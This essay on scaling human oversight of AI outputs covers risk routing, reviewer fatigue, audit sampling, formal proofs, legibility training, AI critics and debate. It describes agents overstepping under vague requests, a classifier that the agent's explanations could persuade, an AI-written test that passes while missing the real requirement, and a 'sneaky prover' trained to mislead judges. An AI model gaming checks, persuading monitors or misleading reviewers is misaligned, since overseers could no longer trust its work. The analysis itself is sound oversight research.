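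Faults of this kind are also hard to catch by reading more outputs. If a router ranks the four missed faults in the running example among the least suspicious outputs, moving the threshold so that people read 400 or 500 may not uncover any of them. The scorer needs a source of information different from the producer's, such as a test that runs the code, or reviewers need to see some outputs that the scorer did not choose.

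To keep its classifier independent, Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from it, so that the agent cannot talk it into approving an action. The classifier did worse at catching overstepping actions when it also saw the agent's messages and command results. In most of the remaining misses that the engineers examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but took a vague request, such as "clean up the PR", as permission for it. The agent presumably read the request the same way. The agent and the classifier are both Claude models, so they may share this fault, although a person in a hurry could make the same mistake.

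Scoring outputs one by one also misses faults that arise only from a combination of outputs. An agent might copy a customer file to a temporary folder and later make the folder public, and neither step would look alarming alone. In a study of how its customers use agents, Anthropic analysed the agents' actions individually, so it could not reconstruct how they combined into longer sequences.

### Too many escalations

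*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simulation to show how lowering the threshold as a precaution, so that people review more outputs, can backfire. The simulation uses a formula to represent a reviewer who tires, and no real people reviewed outputs.

Turan labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, chosen mostly to be hard to judge. He considered 42 safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 fit only to be blocked. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions above the threshold went to the simulated reviewer, whose chance of judging the nth one correctly was

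q(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − N))

The reviewer makes no mistakes in the first N reviews. After that, the chance of a correct judgement falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%, where it stays. Turan then varied the threshold and counted the dangerous actions that got through, either because the router let them pass or because the tired reviewer missed them.

| Reviews before tiring (N) | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through at full escalation |
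|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When the router escalates every action, reach is one, but more faults escape than when it holds back about a third of them. When Turan instead treated the reviewer as infallible and weighted a missed catastrophe at 50 times a false alarm, the policy with the lowest loss was to escalate almost everything. An organisation that chooses its threshold without allowing for fatigue could therefore set it far too low.

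Turan says the result follows from the assumed decline. The mammogram study and Anthropic's test give conflicting evidence on whether real reviewers decline in this way. The percentages also don't apply to practice, because two-thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous by his own labels, whereas nearly everything a working agent proposes is harmless. The labels themselves are debatable, since three language-model reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately when they sorted the same actions (0.52, where zero is chance and one is perfect).

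The order in which people review outputs also matters. In Turan's model, a reviewer may reach a dangerous action already tired from checking harmless ones. If the reviewer took the riskiest actions first, each additional escalation would come at the end of the queue and could not worsen the judgements before it, so escalating more would never let more faults through. A team can sort finished reports this way, but a person approving an agent's commands as they come up has to take them in the order they arrive.

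People who receive too many approval requests also find ways to stop them, and the actions then run without human review. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions.

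Reid and colleagues propose capping each reviewer's load by risk level and time period. When the load exceeds the cap, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. This prevents reviews from quietly becoming less thorough while every output still goes to a person.

### Auditing what nobody read

The 64% in the running example depends on knowing that the day had 20 faults. A real team would know only that its reviewers found 12 or 13 of them. Its records would look the same whether the router missed four faults a day or 40. To find out, somebody has to read an audit sample, a set of outputs drawn at random from those the router let pass.

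Suppose a reviewer reads n such outputs and all are sound. If the true fault rate among the unread outputs were p, a clean sample would occur with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives, for small p,

p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound on the fault rate, in the sense that any higher rate would have produced a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The formula assumes that the reader recognises every fault. A reader who recognises only a share d finds a fault in a given output with probability p × d, and the bound becomes

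p ≈ 3/(n × d)

If the team reads 50 of the 700 unread outputs and finds no faults, the upper bound on the fault rate is 6%, or 42 faulty outputs a day. If the reader catches only 80% of faults (d = 0.8), the bound rises to 7.5%, or about 52. The true number is 4. The sample has only about a 26% chance of including any of those four, and the chance of finding one is about 21% because the reader may overlook it. On roughly four days out of five, the team would read for five hours, find nothing, and learn very little.

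The detection rate may also be lower in an audit than in ordinary review, because only about one in 175 unread outputs is faulty and people are most likely to miss rare targets. At d = 0.6, the upper bound after 50 clean reads is 10%.

Pooling audits over several days helps, provided that neither the model nor the work changes during that time. Over 20 working days the team would audit 1,000 outputs and could expect to recognise four or five faults. If it recognises five, its estimate of the fault rate is 5/(1,000 × 0.8) = 0.63%, or 4.4 unread faults a day. With so few faults found, the 95% range is still about 1.4 to 10 a day. Even if the figure of 16 faults a day reaching reviewers is exact, reach could be anywhere from 61% to 92%. The audit takes 100 hours of reading, which must come either from additional staff time or from time reviewers would otherwise spend on outputs the router selects.

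Stratified sampling raises the chance of finding a fault with the same number of reads. The team divides the unread outputs into groups and samples the riskier groups more heavily. Suppose 100 of the 700 touch payments or personal data and contain three of the four faults, while the other 600 are routine and contain one. If the team reads 40 from the sensitive group and 10 from the routine group, the chance of sampling at least one fault rises from 26% to about 79%.

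The team then has to weight the faults it finds. Each fault in the sensitive sample counts as 100/40 = 2.5 faults, and each fault in the routine sample as 600/10 = 60. Because the draw within each group is random, the estimate is correct on average even if the team has misjudged which group is riskier. But each fault found in the routine sample adds 60 to the estimate, so misjudging the risk makes the estimate vary more from sample to sample. Skipping the routine group would be worse, because faults there that neither the router nor the team suspects could go unnoticed indefinitely.

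### Planted errors

All these calculations need a value for d. Planted faults can provide one, but an audit can't, because auditors overlook faults too. Reid and colleagues suggest using invented failures, outputs already known to be bad, and replays of past near misses. For past cases where the right answer is uncertain, they recommend first having people judge them with ample time and resources, then checking how many of the same faults overseers catch under their normal load. The difference shows how much the working conditions reduce detection.

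Planting errors directly in the reviewers' queue measures only d. If the organisation plants them before the router instead, it can estimate both r and d by counting how many reach a person and how many of those the reviewer recognises. If reviewers recognise 40 of the 50 planted errors they see, d is about 0.8, with a 95% range of roughly 0.67 to 0.89.

Planting errors can lead an organisation to overestimate how well its reviewers detect faults. Someone has to invent or select the errors, which favours faults that people already know how to recognise. Planting them also makes faults more common, which itself improves detection. Five planted faults a day among the 300 routed outputs would raise the number of faulty ones from 16 to 21. Reviewers who learn that they are being tested may also read more carefully for a while, which improves their work but inflates the estimate. If a reviewer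 approves a planted fault, the organisation has to withdraw it before it reaches a customer.

### Review at a few checkpoints

Routing treats outputs as separate items, but when an agent works through a long task, most of its steps depend on a few early decisions. People can review those decisions and leave the rest. They seem to take such decisions more seriously than single actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval but only 3% of its requests to run single actions. However, users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they found a fault.

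Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested human checkpoints in 280 runs of a system of AI agents that carries out economic research, from choosing a question to drafting the paper. In the controlled version, a person had to approve the research question and the argument for treating a statistical pattern as causal, both before they could see the results, and later the decision to publish. In the comparison version, agents running on the same language model worked from start to finish unchecked. Three experts who did not know which version they were judging then looked for critical defects.

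In the main experiment of 200 runs, 72% of the unchecked runs failed, against 16% of the controlled ones. The checkpoints cannot take all the credit, because the controlled version also handed data preparation and statistical estimation to fixed code instead of code that the model wrote afresh. Zhu and colleagues separated the two changes in the remaining 80 runs, with 20 for each combination:

| | No checkpoints | Three checkpoints |
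|---|---|---|
| Model writes its own code | 70% failed | 45% failed |
| Fixed code | 35% failed | 20% failed |

With fixed code in place, the checkpoints cut failures from seven of 20 runs (35%) to four (20%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across both rows, 21 of 40 runs failed without checkpoints and 13 of 40 with them, which suggests that checkpoints help but doesn't establish it. Fixed code alone halved the failures without needing a reviewer.

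The scoring also favours the checkpoints. If a person refused to approve a flawed study, Zhu and colleagues counted the run as a contained failure, not a failed run. That is reasonable for measuring what gets out, but a reviewer who rejected every study would have a failure rate of zero. Of the 100 controlled runs in the main experiment, 35 lacked a credible argument for cause and effect, yet only 16 counted as failures for any reason, so people must have stopped at least 19 flawed studies. In one, a standard check showed that the groups being compared were already diverging before the policy that the study claimed to evaluate. Early AI drafts played this down, and the human lead refused to approve publication.

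Zhu and colleagues do not report how long people spent at each checkpoint or how many sound studies they rejected. The experiment therefore cannot show whether reviewing at three checkpoints catches more faults per hour than spending the same time on the finished papers.

The results may help in deciding where to place checkpoints. The gap between the two versions was widest for a population register from Qing-dynasty China, where 88% of unchecked runs failed, compared with 16% of controlled ones. Zhu and colleagues suggest that oversight helps most when the material is unfamiliar to the model. However, the gap did not closely follow familiarity among the other three datasets, and each figure is based on 25 runs.

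### What Article 14 requires

Organisations in the EU must also check whether the law lets them leave outputs unread. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, stay alert to automation bias, and interpret, override and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

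These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start taking effect in August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), they will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. Ordinary coding agents are not on the Act's list.

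Article 14 does not generally require a person to read every output. The exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt some police and border uses. For other high-risk systems, selective review can satisfy the article if overseers can still do what it requires. A router could prevent this, because overseers who see only the outputs selected by a score cannot notice abnormal behaviour in the rest. An organisation that relies on routing would therefore have a much stronger case if it also reviewed an audit sample. This is an interpretation of the text, which no court can test until the duties apply.

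Yorke also analysed 37 British and EU documents on the use of AI by public bodies. The documents call for testing and human oversight, but do not consistently call for organisations to report how a routing score works or which outputs it selects. She does not conclude that an organisation could lawfully skip those checks. Under the Act, a public body that builds a classifier on a bought-in model and runs it under its own name may count as the provider, and would then have to design the oversight measures as well as staff them.

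## Cutting the work before it reaches reviewers

Routing changes which outputs people read, but all 1,000 still arrive. An organisation can also act earlier, on the people and systems that produce the outputs, so that fewer arrive or each takes less time to check.

Suppose that a limit on submissions halves the running example from 1,000 outputs a day to 500, and the number of faulty outputs falls in proportion, from 20 to 10. The load is then 3,000 minutes, so the same team can read 300 of the 500. Reach rises to 0.6 and the share of faults caught to 0.48, and 5.2 faults pass each day instead of 15.2. The limit also keeps out 490 sound outputs, a loss that r × d does not measure. Whether the limit is worthwhile depends on how much of the excluded work people wanted.

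### arXiv's limits

arXiv is a free repository where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review. Volunteer moderators check that each submission is in the right category and of scholarly interest, but they do not referee it. In September 2026 they faced 40,363 submissions, about twice as many as two years earlier and four times as many as ten years earlier. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv's own announcement, adds that these led to almost 9,000 support tickets, or about 22 for every 100 papers.

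Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has allowed each submitter at most two new papers per calendar month. Boboris explains that the effort of writing a paper used to set a practical limit, but AI tools have removed it, and calls the rule a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Rejected papers count towards the two because moderators spend time on them too, and a paper with several authors counts only against the person who uploads it, as The Insider reports. The science blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round the limit by taking turns to upload.

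The limit rests on the claim that a fairly small share of authors send many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time, as Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by The Insider. If that is true, a limit per person removes much of the load and little of the good work. It doesn't address growth in the number of people submitting, but arXiv has a separate rule for newcomers. Since January 2026, first-time submitters have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field, whereas an email address at a research institution used to be enough (Library Learning Space, 2026).

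Some of arXiv's other measures move the work of judging papers elsewhere or create more of it. *Attention Authors* (2025) announced that computer scientists may post review articles and position papers on arXiv only after a journal or conference has accepted them. This spares arXiv's moderators some work, but referees at journals and conferences now have to read the papers first. Ordinary research papers are exempt, and The Decoder notes that arXiv may extend the rule to other fields.

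arXiv also threatens a year's suspension for authors who submit unchecked AI output. The evidence has to be beyond dispute, such as references to papers that do not exist or a chatbot's comments left in the text, according to CERN Courier (2026). A critic quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* objects that staff would have to judge every case and answer every appeal, and that thousands of manuscripts a year could qualify. A threat may still deter people whom arXiv never has to punish. But every suspension costs staff time, whereas software can enforce a limit of two papers a month without anyone reading a word.

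From November 2025, SocArXiv, a repository for the social sciences, turned away most papers about AI for roughly three months. Its director, Cohen (2026), explains that this was partly to relieve its moderators and partly to gain time to write a policy. Screening by topic was crude, since it excluded good papers about AI models along with bad ones.

### Closing the door to outside code

Open-source software projects have gone further. Their maintainers, often volunteers, traditionally accepted proposed changes, called pull requests, from anyone. In February 2026 GitHub gave them settings to switch off pull requests or accept them only from named collaborators. The software engineer Danjou writes in *GitHub Is Thinking About Killing Pull Requests* that a contribution once took hours to write, which kept the volume manageable and showed that the contributor cared. Now someone can paste a bug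 report into an AI tool and submit the result in under a minute, while the review takes at least as long as before.

Danjou cites an estimate by one experienced maintainer that one in ten AI-generated pull requests is legitimate. If each review takes half an hour, reviewers spend five hours for every useful contribution. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying people for finding vulnerabilities after the share of security reports they could confirm fell below 5%. But removing the reward does not always stop the bad submissions. Hackaday's *What About The Droid Attack On The Repos?* (2026) cites the developer Jeff Geerling, who pays no bounties and has the same problem.

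Godot, a game engine, bans autonomous agents and any substantial use of AI to write code. Hackaday's *Godot’s New Contributing Policy Adds Barriers For AI Slop* (2026) attributes the ban partly to the effect on reviewers' morale. Reviewers used to teach newcomers through their comments, but people who submit AI-written changes often have no interest in learning. By November 2026, Open Source Says No, a website that tracks such policies, listed 22 projects that ban AI-generated contributions. Enforcing a ban requires someone to judge whether a model wrote the code, and careless contributors will ignore the rule that honest ones follow.

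A rule about who may contribute needs no such judgement. The project Pi automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers do not yet trust. Ronacher (2026) defends this in *The Final Bottleneck*, arguing that when work arrives faster than people can handle it, a bigger queue only postpones the failure. His example is OpenClaw, an AI agent project with more than 2,500 open pull requests, many of which will be too out of date to merge by the time anyone reads them.

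Some projects no longer accept outside code. The drawing tool tldraw refuses external pull requests, and its creator asked why he would want someone else to write the code if writing it is the easy part. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) reports that the maintainers of such projects prefer to run their own agents. These agents can still produce more code than the maintainers can read, but the maintainers now control the volume.

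When a project shuts out strangers, one who finds and fixes a bug has no way to send in the fix. Trusting insiders is also risky. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, points out that in two notorious attacks, the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, the malicious releases came from accounts already trusted by the project. Shutting out strangers makes a team better protected against such attacks only if it spends the saved hours reading its own members' code more carefully.

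### Naito's load score and cap

A limit of two papers a month treats a four-page note and a 120-page treatise alike. Naito's proposal, Flow-by-Flow, instead estimates the load of each submission from features that software can count, such as a patent application's claims, pages and cited references. It is meant for patent offices, journals and other institutions where anyone may submit, errors do serious harm and no machine can establish correctness. Neither people nor AI judge the content at this stage, because people would use up the time the scheme is meant to protect, and an AI could make the same mistakes that review is meant to catch.

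For each feature, let x be the submission's count divided by the median count in a fixed set of earlier submissions from the same field. The score is

S = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × …

where each weight w expresses how strongly that feature lengthens review. With every weight set to one, an application with twice the median number of claims, pages and references scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. An application with ten times the median number of claims, but only a fifth of the median pages and references, scores 10. Without the floor at one, it would score 10 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4 and look lighter than an ordinary application.

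Naito multiplies the features because examiners compare each claim with each cited document, so the number of comparisons grows with the number of claims times the number of documents. Nobody has checked such a score against real review times. He proposes that each institution fit the weights to its own records and add the features instead if that predicts review times better.

The institution also caps the hours its reviewers spend in each period. The cap applies to hours actually worked, so a wrong score cannot overload anyone. If an office caps review at 100 hours a week but admits 120 hours of work a week, its examiners still review at full depth for 100 hours and carry the other 20 over. After ten weeks the backlog is 200 hours, and a new application waits two weeks. To stop the backlog from growing, the office has to admit less work.

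A submission goes straight into the queue if it comes from a verified person who has not used up a personal allowance and if its score is below a threshold. Anything else has to take a slower route, for which Naito sets four requirements:

1. The route must not involve any judgement of the content.
2. It must not use up reviewers' time in proportion to the number of submissions that take it.
3. The submitter must pay in the time of a verified person, not in money. Otherwise a fee high enough to restrain a rich company would exclude nearly everyone else.
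4. Each submission must carry its own cost, so that no single payment or certificate clears a whole batch.

Naito describes a waiting room to show that the requirements are compatible. The submitter proves their identity, waits for a time that grows with the score, proves their identity again and receives a code that admits one submission. If the base time is two hours and the threshold is 4, an application that scores 8 requires a four-hour wait. Submitting 100,000 AI-written drafts at the base rate would take 200,000 hours of verified waiting, or about 100 working years. Naito does not recommend building the waiting room, because it would burden disabled people and people in remote places too heavily. He asks for a less burdensome design that meets the same requirements.

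Submitters will adapt to any published score. After the European Patent Office introduced fees for excess claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the breadth of their protection. A language model can now compress a specification in seconds to fit a page limit. Combining several features makes the score harder to evade, though Naito expects it to become ineffective eventually. He would therefore start with limits per person and the cap on hours, and add the score only if submissions become denser. His growth model also supports this order.

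A limit of two papers a month at arXiv could lower the number of papers without much changing the number of pages. arXiv's moderators complain that authors artificially split research into several papers, and the limit gives those authors a reason to merge them again.

### Who loses from a limit

Two complaints follow every such scheme. It keeps out good work, and rich submitters find a way round it.

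Naito responds to the complaint about good work by arguing that a right to submit has never been a right to immediate processing. Hospitals accept every patient but treat the most urgent first. His design secures the filing date at submission, so an inventor who waits does not lose priority to a rival. He also argues that when an office has more work than it can do, some applications get only a cursory look, and hurried reviewers may rely on the applicant's reputation. An unknown inventor may therefore do worse with a rushed review than by waiting for a proper one.

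This is persuasive where the overload is real and the only harm is delay. It is less persuasive for a hard limit such as arXiv's, since a researcher with three good papers in October has to hold one back or find a co-author to upload it. A scheme that ignores content on principle also cannot favour good work over bad, so a long, original patent application waits exactly as long as a long, worthless one. Naito accepts this in order to save reviewers' time, but it means the score can be fair only about load.

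Naito concedes more about wealth. Suppose a company expects to gain 10,000 from an application and pays someone 30 an hour to wait. Four hours of waiting would cost it 120, too little to deter it. The base time would have to exceed 166 hours to do that. Waiting stops people who send thousands of submissions worth little each, but everyone else can weigh the wait against what the submission is worth to them. Naito argues that time is more evenly distributed than money, and that an equal allowance per person protects small submitters. But he also cites research showing that poorer people usually suffer most from such hurdles, and he does not claim that the design makes access equal.

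The law also limits caps. In 2007 the US patent office adopted a rule allowing each applicant 25 claims as of right, but withdrew it in 2009 after a court challenge. Naito thinks a cap would be much harder to justify in the courts, where access is a right. Journals and private platforms can try one without new legislation, and he expects them to do so first.

These examples provide no evidence that limits improve review. arXiv's rule is too recent to judge, and projects that stop accepting outside submissions rarely publish their fault rates afterward. The arithmetic at the start of the section shows only what should happen if reviewers spend the saved time on the remaining work.

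### Tests in place of reading

If a machine can check the work, a reviewer may not have to read all of it. Programmers already rely on tests, which are programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with what the programmer expects. The reviewer can read the test instead of the code. This helps only if the test is shorter than the code and checks for the right results.

Suppose a company wants to remove email addresses from customers' messages before it publishes them. An AI system delivers this function and a test:

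```python
def hide_emails(text):
    return text.replace("@", "[at]")

def test_hide_emails():
    result = hide_emails("Write to ana@example.com")
    assert "@" not in result
```

The test passes, but the published message reads "Write to ana[at]example.com", so anyone can still write to Ana. The company wanted the address removed, and the test only checks that the @ symbol is gone. A reviewer who sees a green tick next to "test_hide_emails" will probably approve the function, but one who compares the last line with the company's request can spot the fault in seconds, without looking at the function.

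A stricter test might require the exact result "Write to [email removed]". The old function would fail it, but a function that returned that sentence for every message would pass. A test checks only the inputs somebody thought of, so the reviewer also has to ask which inputs are missing.

It matters who writes the test. In the example, one system wrote both the code and the test and made the same mistake in each, much as a router can miss the same errors as the model it scores. A person who writes the test before the AI writes the code has at least stated the requirement independently, but L has to include the time this takes.

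Suppose good tests automatically stop 12 of the day's 20 faulty outputs. Reviewers read a random 300 of the remaining 988 and recognise 80% of the faulty ones they see. They catch about two of the remaining eight, so the tests and reviewers together stop about 14 of the 20, compared with 4.8 without the tests. The reviewers would probably do a little worse, because the tests have removed the easy faults, the remaining ones are rarer, and people tend to relax when an output has passed a test.

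### What remains to be read in a formal proof

In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or an AI system writes a precise statement and its proof in a formal language, and the software checks every step. An accepted proof covers every case in the statement, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. Engineers have used proof assistants to verify cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems, according to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, but even experts found the proofs slow to write. AI systems have now made them much less work to write.

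The largest example so far concerns Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long. A reviewer had exposed a serious gap in an earlier version two months into an intensive check, and Wiles took a year to repair it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that in August 2026 a team of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof in 11 days, following a simplified version of Wiles's argument. The Lean proof has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. Reading it at one second per line would take about 3,600 hours, or close to two years of full-time work.

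Nobody has to do that in order to believe the theorem. What a person does have to check is short:

- **The statement.** Lean proves whatever it is given. If someone had typed the condition as "n is greater than 2 and less than 2", no number would satisfy it, and Lean would accept a trivial proof of a statement about nothing. Anthropic ran a comparison program, which confirmed that the theorem matches the version in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics.
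- **The definitions in the statement.** For Fermat these are simple, since the theorem mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers. A theorem about more advanced objects may depend on pages of definitions, and a mistake in one of them could turn it into a different theorem.
- **The assumptions.** A Lean proof can take extra claims for granted or leave steps blank under the keyword "sorry". Anthropic's companion document, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, states that this proof contains no blanks and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

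Machine-checked proofs also depend on the checker being correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed that this assumption can fail, using a bug, since patched, that made Lean accept a bogus proof.

If the agents defined an intermediate concept oddly somewhere in the 13 million lines, Fermat's theorem would still follow, because its statement does not mention that concept. But a mathematician who wants to reuse one of the 29,500 intermediate theorems has to read that theorem's statement and definitions first, so people can skip this reading only if they need nothing but the final theorem.

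The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate community effort to formalise the theorem, examined the proof and expects such techniques to reduce referees' workload. He describes checking mathematics written by language models as "typically an extremely costly human-led process" today. Lean can confirm that a theorem is true, but this doesn't show people why it matters. Although Anthropic has an interest in its own model's success, it does not think a formal proof should replace an explanation that people can follow.

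New mathematics takes much more work to review when it comes without a formal proof. If a manuscript includes a Lean proof, a specialist can start with the statement, definitions and assumptions. Otherwise, someone has to follow the whole argument, and Anthropic notes that understanding a new result well enough to trust it can take months or even years.

Fermat's theorem is an unusually favourable case because its statement takes one line and its proof takes millions. For a compiler, the statement has to describe the meaning of an entire programming language, and a person must check that description. Much of the work that overseers read has no formal statement, because nobody can write down in Lean what makes a legal argument fair or a medical summary complete. Tests and proofs help most when an exact specification of the work is shorter than the work itself.

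### Making the work itself easier to check

When machines can't do the checking, some institutions require producers to submit work that a person can judge faster. Physics Today reports that arXiv now requires an English version of every paper, partly because moderators cannot assess text in languages they cannot read. The graphics project Mesa requires contributors to understand the code they submit, so that reviewers can ask them questions about it. This addresses the lost-intent problem that practitioners describe.

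Developers can also train a model to write work that is easier to check. The best-known experiment is in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, published in 2024 by Kirchner, Chen, Edwards and colleagues at OpenAI. They first found that training a model only to get the right answers to school mathematics problems made its solutions harder for people to check. People with little time made nearly twice as many mistakes judging these solutions as they did judging those of a less heavily trained model.

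The remedy was a game between a small model, the verifier, and a larger one, the prover. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover played two roles. In the helpful role, it was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role, it was rewarded for incorrect solutions that did so. The researchers then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the cycle. The verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful prover had to write solutions that a weaker reader could follow.

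As training went on, human judges under time pressure also became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions. They became less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's, so the same training had made that prover better at misleading people. Making the helpful prover clearer also meant that it solved fewer problems than a model trained for correctness alone, a loss the researchers called a legibility tax.

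Whether the tax is worthwhile depends on how much reading time it saves. Suppose training cuts a check in the running example from six minutes to three, with no change in the detection rate. The team can now read 600 outputs instead of 300, so the share of faults caught doubles to 48% and the other 52% pass. If the trained model makes no more than about 29 faults a day, compared with 20 before training, fewer than the original 15.2 will get through. If it made 35, the organisation would be worse off, even though its reviewers would catch more faults than before.

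The experiment used school problems with known answers, which the training needed to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones. Nobody has an answer key for a new legal brief or a large software change. Rewarding a model for convincing its readers is also risky, since developers already report that clean, conventional code makes them less wary. To find out whether a model's work has become easier to check or only easier to believe, an organisation would have to give reviewers both sound and faulty outputs and count their mistakes on each.

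## AI critics and debates that help reviewers find errors

Measures that cut the review load still leave outputs that a person has to judge. The team in the running example reads 300 outputs a day, 6 of which are faulty, and on average misses about one of them. An AI critic, a model that points out possible faults in another model's output, might help reviewers catch faults they would otherwise miss. Like a summarising tool, it raises review capacity only if reviewers still judge the output itself.

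### What a critic receives and returns

OpenAI built CriticGPT, the best-known early critic, to review code written by ChatGPT. It receives a user's request and the answer, and returns a list of comments, each attached to a quoted passage of the answer (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*).

In one example, a user asked for a function that opens files only inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's function checked whether a file's path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT quoted that check and flagged that someone could bypass it with a similarly named folder. For example, a path starting with "/safedir_old" would pass. A reviewer can confirm this flaw in seconds but might never have thought of it without help.

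To train its critic model, CriticGPT, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. To keep the bugs from being too easy to find, OpenAI also asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. A second model learned to predict these rankings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that this model rated highly.

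The researchers tested the critic on planted bugs and on natural ones, which were mistakes that ChatGPT had made and a human rater had caught. The planted bugs were harder for people to find and usually more serious. The natural bugs were more realistic, but the sample excluded any mistakes the raters had missed.

Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed the same code, typically for about 50 minutes per example. CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. On code with natural bugs, raters who did not know who had written each critique preferred the model's to the human's 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and then to their unfamiliarity with some software libraries and the difficulty of the bugs. They think some people could have outperformed CriticGPT.

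Other contractors started from a form filled in with the critic's comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often added their own. Their critiques covered serious problems more completely than those of people working alone, but no more completely than the critic's. They also contained fewer invented problems than the critic's. The contractors therefore improved the critic's work mostly by removing bad comments, not by finding problems it had missed.

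CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, a second rater read the answer and the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Part of the difference arises because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem. The critiques may also have persuaded some raters of problems that weren't real, since there was no answer key to check their judgments against.

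These results are dated, because the critic was a GPT-4 model and the code samples were short, whereas today's agents change many files at once. But the results still show how a critic can help a reviewer and where it can waste the reviewer's time.

### More faults found, more false alarms

CriticGPT invented problems and complained about trivial ones much more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. OpenAI could adjust this balance without retraining the critic. For each piece of code, the software produced 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest

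score = R + b × n

where R is the predicted human rating, n the number of passages the critique comments on, and b a bonus for each passage. A larger b favours longer lists. McAleese and colleagues do not know which setting is best.

For a team with fixed hours, the best setting depends on how long it takes to dismiss a false alarm. Suppose that takes three minutes, on top of the usual six-minute review. One version of the critic raises the detection rate from 80% to 90% and flags 10% of sound outputs. A more talkative version raises it to 95% but flags 60% of sound outputs. With 1,800 minutes a day, the team gets these results:

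| | Outputs reviewed | Detection rate | Share of faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 300 | 80% | 24% |
| Short lists | 286 | 90% | 26% |
| Long lists | 232 | 95% | 22% |

The critic that finds the most faults in each output leaves the team worse off than no critic would, because reviewers spend so much time on its mistaken criticisms.

The share of sound outputs flagged matters this much because 98% of outputs in the example are sound. OpenAI's two main test sets contained only code with a known bug, so they do not measure how often the critic would object to correct code. Even the shorter lists would produce about 28 false alarms a day and at most six correct flags. If reviewers find that five in six flags are wrong, they may start dismissing flags without reading them, which would lower the detection rate again.

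### Debate

A critic's objection may be wrong, and in the basic set-up nobody answers it. In a debate, two models, often copies of the same one, argue for different answers, and a human judge decides which is right.

In principle, the judge has to check only the point in dispute. Suppose one model produces a 60-step calculation and a second model claims that step 41 is wrong. If the first model defends step 41 and neither disputes the other steps, the judge can settle the dispute by checking that step. At one minute per step, L falls from an hour to a minute, plus the time to read the arguments. When the disputed step is complicated, the models can argue about its parts until they reach something the judge can check.

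Debate saves reviewers time only if the opposing model finds the fault. Two copies of one model may make the same mistake. If they do, neither will point it out, and the judge won't know to look there. Some faults also can't be traced to a single step. A report can mislead because of what it omits, and a legal argument can fail because a dozen slightly weak points add up.

Debate also depends on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* points out that a model arguing for a wrong answer is under pressure to make the most compelling case it can. This pressure is useful if it brings out the best evidence on both sides, but harmful if the judge cannot tell a good argument from one that is only persuasive.

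The early experiments with human judges were encouraging. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that judges did better after a debate than after hearing a single adviser. Khan and colleagues also found that a stronger single adviser made judges less accurate, because the judges agreed with it more often.

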